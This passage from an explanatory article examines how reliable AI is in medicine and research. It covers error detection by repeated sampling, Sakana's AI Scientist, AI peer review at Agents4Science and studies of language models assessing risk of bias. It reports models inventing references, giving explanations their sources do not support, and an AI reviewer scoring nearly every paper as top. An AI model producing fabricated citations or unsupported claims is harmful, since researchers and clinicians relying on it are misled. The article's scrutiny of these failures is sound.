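Both models did worst on the 125 questions about what was abnormal in an image, where a doctor would most want help. GPT-4o answered 13.6% of them correctly. Filtering raised its accuracy to 36.4%, but left only 11 questions, of which GPT-4o got 4 right. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 12.8% to 9.7% after filtering. Wienholt and colleagues conclude that general models like these are not yet suitable for making diagnoses on their own.

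The check cost about $0.72 a question and took about six seconds when the steps ran in parallel. Generating the 15 answers cost only $0.11, and the rest went on comparing every answer with every other in both directions, 210 comparisons in all. The total is roughly a hundred times the price of one answer. A hospital might accept that for a difficult scan, but a company running a free chatbot with hundreds of millions of users probably would not. Andreas Kirsch, the AI researcher Scientific American interviewed in 2024, thought paying "a little extra" for more samples was worth it.

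*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports a score of 0.87 for GPT-4o on medical licensing questions, based only on the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers. This method takes less computation than repeated sampling, but answers to an exam with fixed options are much easier to check than answers to a patient's open question.

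Simply asking a model to spot false answers worked less well. In *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built 10,000 pairs of medical questions and answers and asked models which answers were false. The best model had an F1 score of 0.625 on the hardest cases, where 1 would mean that it caught every false answer and raised no false alarms. Each of those cases had already fooled all three models that the team used to select them. The models, all now old, did better when they were given relevant medical knowledge or allowed to reply "not sure".

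Doctors also need to know how strong the evidence for a claim is. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested 22 open models on grading the evidence behind clinical claims, and their stated grades were no better than chance. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal states did better, with a median score of 0.72. But it relied largely on wording and did not carry over to new topics or grading systems, so a hospital couldn't yet depend on it.

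### Consistency in the newest models

Most of these studies used models that companies have since replaced. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study published on 24 November, tested 18 more recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the team measured how often a model was right every time across repeated attempts at all four.

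The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, they averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve every group when one success in several tries was enough, so they failed mostly through inconsistency rather than lack of ability. Repeated sampling can expose inconsistent errors, which suggests that methods like semantic entropy can still detect some errors in the strongest models. But semantic entropy repeats only one wording, so it would miss errors when a model consistently answers one variant of a question correctly and another incorrectly.

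The team built the questions from ones that at least one of five models had already got wrong, and none of the examples they describe is clinical, so the 85.8% is not an error rate for medical advice. Images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with images than with text. A hospital choosing software to read scans could think a model considerably more dependable than it is if it relies on a test in which each question is asked only once.

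## What does she fear when AI writes and judges research?

In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced The AI Scientist, a system in which language models write research papers and another language model reviews them. Verspoor had warned in *Nature* two months earlier that using one language model to evaluate another can be circular. In an article about the new system for The Conversation, which ScienceAlert republished, she extended that doubt to science as a whole. She feared that cheap papers of uncertain value would pile up faster than people could check them.

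### How The AI Scientist works

The system does research in machine learning. It proposes ideas for papers and scores each one for similarity to published work in Semantic Scholar, a searchable index of research. It discards any idea that is too similar. It then writes the code for an experiment, runs it, plots the results and drafts a paper with references. Finally, a language model reviews the draft for quality and novelty, as a journal's human referees would. Sakana put the cost at about US$15 a paper, though *AI researchers are coming* (Sachs, 2026) gives that as the lowest price.

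Verspoor wasn't surprised that the output looked like science. Millions of papers and many peer reviews are free online, so a model has plenty of examples to copy. But she wrote that "good science requires novelty", and that finding it takes judgement about how much a result would add.

Sakana's similarity check is a weak substitute for that judgement. An idea may resemble nothing in the index because it is new, or because everyone who thought of it before considered it pointless. The check may also pass an old idea under a new name. The review step relies on a language model to judge research, and Verspoor called it an open question whether one can. She noted that the system's own reviewer rated its papers "weak at best".

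She also pointed out that Sakana had chosen an easy kind of science to automate. Its experiments consist of code, which is structured text that a model can learn to write, whereas a biologist has to grow cells.

### Paper mills, reviewers and model collapse

Science already has paper mills, businesses that produce fake research papers in bulk. Verspoor expected them to get worse once anyone could make a paper with $15 and "a vague initial prompt". The time needed to check a paper doesn't fall in the same way. If three referees each spend four hours on a paper, 100 papers generated for $1,500 would use up 1,200 hours of referees' time. She thought peer review was "arguably already broken".

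She also wrote that model collapse "may" happen, meaning that models trained on the output of earlier models become worse at producing anything new. This is the most speculative of her objections. Rare material disappears first. Suppose an unusual idea appears in 1% of papers and a model reproduces it at the same rate. The chance that a batch of 100 AI-written papers doesn't contain the idea is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a later model trained only on that batch could not learn it. But the original papers still exist, and developers can keep training on them.

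Her last concern was trust. Few readers can repeat the experiments they read about, so they rely on the honesty and care of the people who did them. She asked how much trust an AI scientist deserves, but did not answer the question.

She still supported some uses of AI in research. She recommended search tools such as Elicit, scite and Consensus, which help scientists find and combine existing work, and PubTator, which picks out the genes and diseases that a paper discusses. She also mentioned RobotReviewer, which helps people assess medical evidence. In her view these tools help scientists do their jobs and aren't meant to replace them. Her advice was blunter in the January 2026 Times Higher Education podcast named after it, *‘Use your brain!’ And other pointers from a seasoned computer scientist*. In the 2024 article she conceded that both the quality of the papers and models' ability to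 judge research would probably or possibly improve.

### New results since 2024

The first independent tests supported her concerns. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), Joeran Beel and colleagues ran the system and found that it labelled well-known techniques as new. Coding errors caused 42% of its experiments to fail.

The developers published a study of the system in *Nature* in March 2026. A professor quoted in UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) called it "the dawn of a new chapter in human history", but the evidence was more modest. According to UBC Science's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026), a paper written entirely by the system passed peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. The team had submitted three papers, and workshops usually accept work that the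 main conference would not. Scientific American listed hallucinated references, duplicated figures and a lack of rigour among the problems.

It also reported that the system needed 15 hours and about $140 to produce a passable paper, while a graduate student might need a semester for a first workshop paper. The $140 is roughly nine times the price Verspoor quoted, but still low enough for her argument about volume to hold.

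Mathematics provides far stronger evidence that AI can discover something new. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, discussed them that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the rows are a, b and c, d, then

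determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

Either formula has 3,628,800 terms when written out in full for a table with ten rows. The determinant has a shortcut that makes it easy to compute even for large tables. The proofs establish that the permanent has no such shortcut, meaning that no method using only additions and multiplications can keep the number of steps within a fixed power of the table's size.

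This isn't an imitation of existing papers. Both proofs also have versions written for Lean, a program that checks every step against fixed logical rules. Lean is not a language model, so Verspoor's circularity objection doesn't apply. Such a checker also makes a model's unreliability matter much less. If 99 of a model's 100 attempts are wrong and Lean rejects them all, the remaining proof is still sound.

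Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs, so someone has to read the report of a clinical trial and judge whether the researchers ran it properly. Verspoor doubts that a language model can do that.

### AI as a peer reviewer

She returned to the subject in October 2025, in a comment for Scimex before Agents4Science, an online conference at which AI systems were to be both the main authors and the reviewers. She called replacing human reviewers "hugely problematic". She said AI systems have unavoidable biases because of how developers build them, and are unreliable "at the edge of our knowledge", where science happens. She attributed this unreliability to the statistics of training, since few people have written about a new discovery.

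The proofs of VP ≠ VNP show that models can work at that edge when something else checks the result, but not that a model can do the checking. Verspoor was more open to panels of models that judge together. She found the idea "fascinating" but wanted proper tests first. In the same comment she described peer review as the gold standard of at least the past 40 years, which is hard to reconcile with calling it "arguably already broken". She may have meant that the method is good but there are too many papers for it.

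David Powers of Flinders University attended the conference and reported how it selected papers. The organisers received 315 papers and removed 61 on technical grounds. AI reviewers cut the remaining 254 to 80, and people chose the final 48. One of the three reviewing models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the vast majority of papers the top score of 6 out of 6, so its scores did little to distinguish between them. Armin Chitizadeh of the University of Sydney, who also attended, said that the AI reviewers often overlooked a paper's core ideas and focused on its surface. Still, Powers thought that one of the prize-winning papers, written with heavy AI involvement at every stage, was "truly an excellent paper".

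The developers of The AI Scientist had better results with their own automated reviewer. UBC Science reported that it accurately predicted which papers a conference would accept and gave scores similar to those of human reviewers. But Verspoor's point about imitation applies to reviews too, because a program could predict acceptance by learning what accepted papers look like, without detecting faulty experiments.

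### Her own study of risk of bias

In her 2024 article, Verspoor mentioned a forthcoming study of her own on how well language models assess risk of bias, the chance that flaws in a study's design or conduct have distorted its result. For instance, doctors who know which patients received the new drug may rate them as healthier than they are.

Reviewers of medical evidence commonly assess the risk of bias in trials with a tool called RoB 2, from Cochrane, an organisation known for its systematic reviews. It covers five domains, such as how the researchers assigned patients to groups and how they handled missing data. In each domain the reviewer answers signalling questions, and set rules turn the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The overall rating is generally that of the worst domain.

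The study, *Zero- and few-shot prompting of generative large language models provides weak assessment* (2024), by Simon Šuster, Timothy Baldwin and Verspoor, appeared online three days after her article. The team gave four language models instructions based on Cochrane's guidelines and compared the answers with human reviewers' decisions. In one version a model rated the risk directly, and in the other it answered the signalling questions and the rules produced the rating. On 5,993 direct ratings the models had F1 scores of 0.1 to 0.2, about the same as trivial baselines, and breaking the task into questions didn't help.

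Slides by Šuster, Baldwin and Verspoor (2024), titled *Automating risk-of-bias assessment with generative AI*, give more detail. The ratings came from 218 trials, and the models were ChatGPT, FlanT5XL and two medical ones, Meditron-70B and Med42-70B. On the simpler question of whether the risk was low or not, the F1 score was about 0.5. That sounds better than it is. Human reviewers had rated 29% of the cases as some concerns or high, so a program that flagged every case would catch all of them and be right 29% of the time, for an F1 score of

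2 × 0.29 × 1 / (0.29 + 1) = 0.45

The models also tended not to answer "no information" when a paper didn't mention something. On RoB 1, an older version of the Cochrane tool, they scored 0.3 to 0.6, compared with about 0.7 for RobotReviewer, which its developers had trained for the task. Verspoor wrote that language models "are not great" at this, which is a mild description of these results. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, raised the scores by about 0.2, and the team called it promising.

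### Newer models on the same task

Several teams have since repeated the exercise with better models. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues tested four models on 100 trials with the RoB 2 tool (*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, 2026). Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 and a panel of people rate 50 trials that other reviewers had already rated (*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, 2026). Adam, Agai and colleagues used a different tool on 128 observational studies of industrial chemicals (*Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, 2026).

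The first two teams measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers agree on 70% of trials and would agree on 60% by chance, κ is 0.25. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

| Study | Models | Agreement between model and people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyrhi and colleagues | o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok 3 | κ 0.06 to 0.13 | κ 0.15 to 0.20, from earlier research |
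| Gandhi and colleagues | o3 | κ 0.23 | κ 0.36 |
| Adam and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 64.5% identical ratings | 81.2% identical ratings |

The teams calculated agreement differently, so only the figures within a row are comparable. In every row, the models agree with people less than people agree with each other, but people don't agree very well either. The human ratings are therefore an unreliable standard, which may explain part of the poor result in Verspoor's study. In Gandhi and colleagues' results for individual domains, o3 sometimes agreed with the panel more closely than the original reviewers had.

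The models' mistakes were mostly on the strict side. The o3 model rated 34% of trials as high risk, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the original reviewers. GPT-5-mini was stricter than the human consensus in 32.6% of its ratings and more lenient in only 2.9%. A strict model misses fewer problems, but it makes more work for the people who check its warnings and may lead them to discount a sound trial.

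The best result comes from *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (2026), in which Liang, Sheffield and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on 97 trials. GPT-5's agreement with the human reviewers on the overall rating reached a κ of 0.81. When the team merged the ratings into two categories, GPT-5 was right every time and GPT-3.5, a much older model, was right 97% of the time. The GPT-3.5 score is surprising after Verspoor's results with ChatGPT. All the trials came from a single Cochrane review of programmes to prevent mental illness and may have been unusually easy to classify.

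Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, looked at whether models stick to the RoB 2 rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of ten, correctly recognised whether a follow-up question applied 98.88% of the time. Yet its answers were consistent from the first question to the overall rating in only 45.13% of assessments. The drop is mostly a matter of multiplication. The model's rating of each domain matched the one that the rules would produce from its own answers at these rates:

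0.951 × 0.585 × 0.879 × 0.975 × 0.991 = 0.47

That is almost exactly the share of assessments in which all five domains matched (46.75%). The second domain, which covers departures from the planned treatment, is the main reason the product is so low. Without it, the product would be about 0.81.

This test measures consistency, not correctness, since a model could apply the rules perfectly to wrong answers. The inconsistency is fairly easy to fix, because ordinary software can apply the rules once the model has answered the questions. When Huang and colleagues did this, accuracy rose by between 2% and 24%, depending on the model. Getting the answers right is harder: in a separate test, Gemini 3.1 Pro drew the wrong conclusion 18.63% of the time even when it had found the right passage in a trial report.

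Fine-tuning has done roughly what Verspoor's team expected. In *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* (November 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues trained a small model on 4,321 earlier RoB 1 ratings. Its accuracy on new trials was 73% to 74%, up from 52% to 60% before training, but only a little better than the 68% it would have scored by rating everything as low risk. Two clinicians then checked its output against the trial reports and raised the accuracy to between 82% and 84.5%, without changing any correct rating to a wrong one. This is the kind of supporting tool Verspoor favours. But the researchers didn't measure how the clinicians would have done without the model, so the gain may come more from them than from the model.

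### Invented references and unsupported claims

Fabricated references are the most visible way AI can damage the research literature. In the Deakin University study, ChatGPT invented about a fifth of its citations overall. The rate was 6% for major depression, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, both of which researchers have studied much less. Deakin University's *Where AI actually helps health researchers and where it doesn't* (2026) advises researchers to let AI support a literature search but never to have it generate references for direct citation.

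The model in that study is now old, and newer systems can search for papers while they write, but searching doesn't solve the problem completely. The AI Scientist checks its ideas against the literature, and its papers still contained hallucinated references in 2026. Software can catch many of these by looking up each title, as the organisers of Agents4Science did automatically. Powers reported that the papers with the fewest references also had the lowest share of references that the software could verify.

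A real reference attached to a claim it doesn't support is harder to catch. Liang and colleagues looked for this kind of error in GPT-5's explanations of its risk-of-bias ratings. Software retrieved the five most relevant passages from each trial report, and a model judged whether they supported the explanation. The model found support in only 64.3% of cases, even though the ratings were usually close to the human ones.

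GPT-5 judged whether its own explanations were supported, a circular arrangement that Verspoor objected to in 2024. The share of supported explanations also rose as the software supplied more passages, so some of the missing evidence was probably elsewhere in the report, and the true rate of unsupported claims could be well below a third. When the team had GPT-5 write its assessments with minimal reasoning, the share with support fell from 65.5% to 55.9%. Researchers who choose a faster or cheaper setting may therefore get more claims they can't trace to a source.
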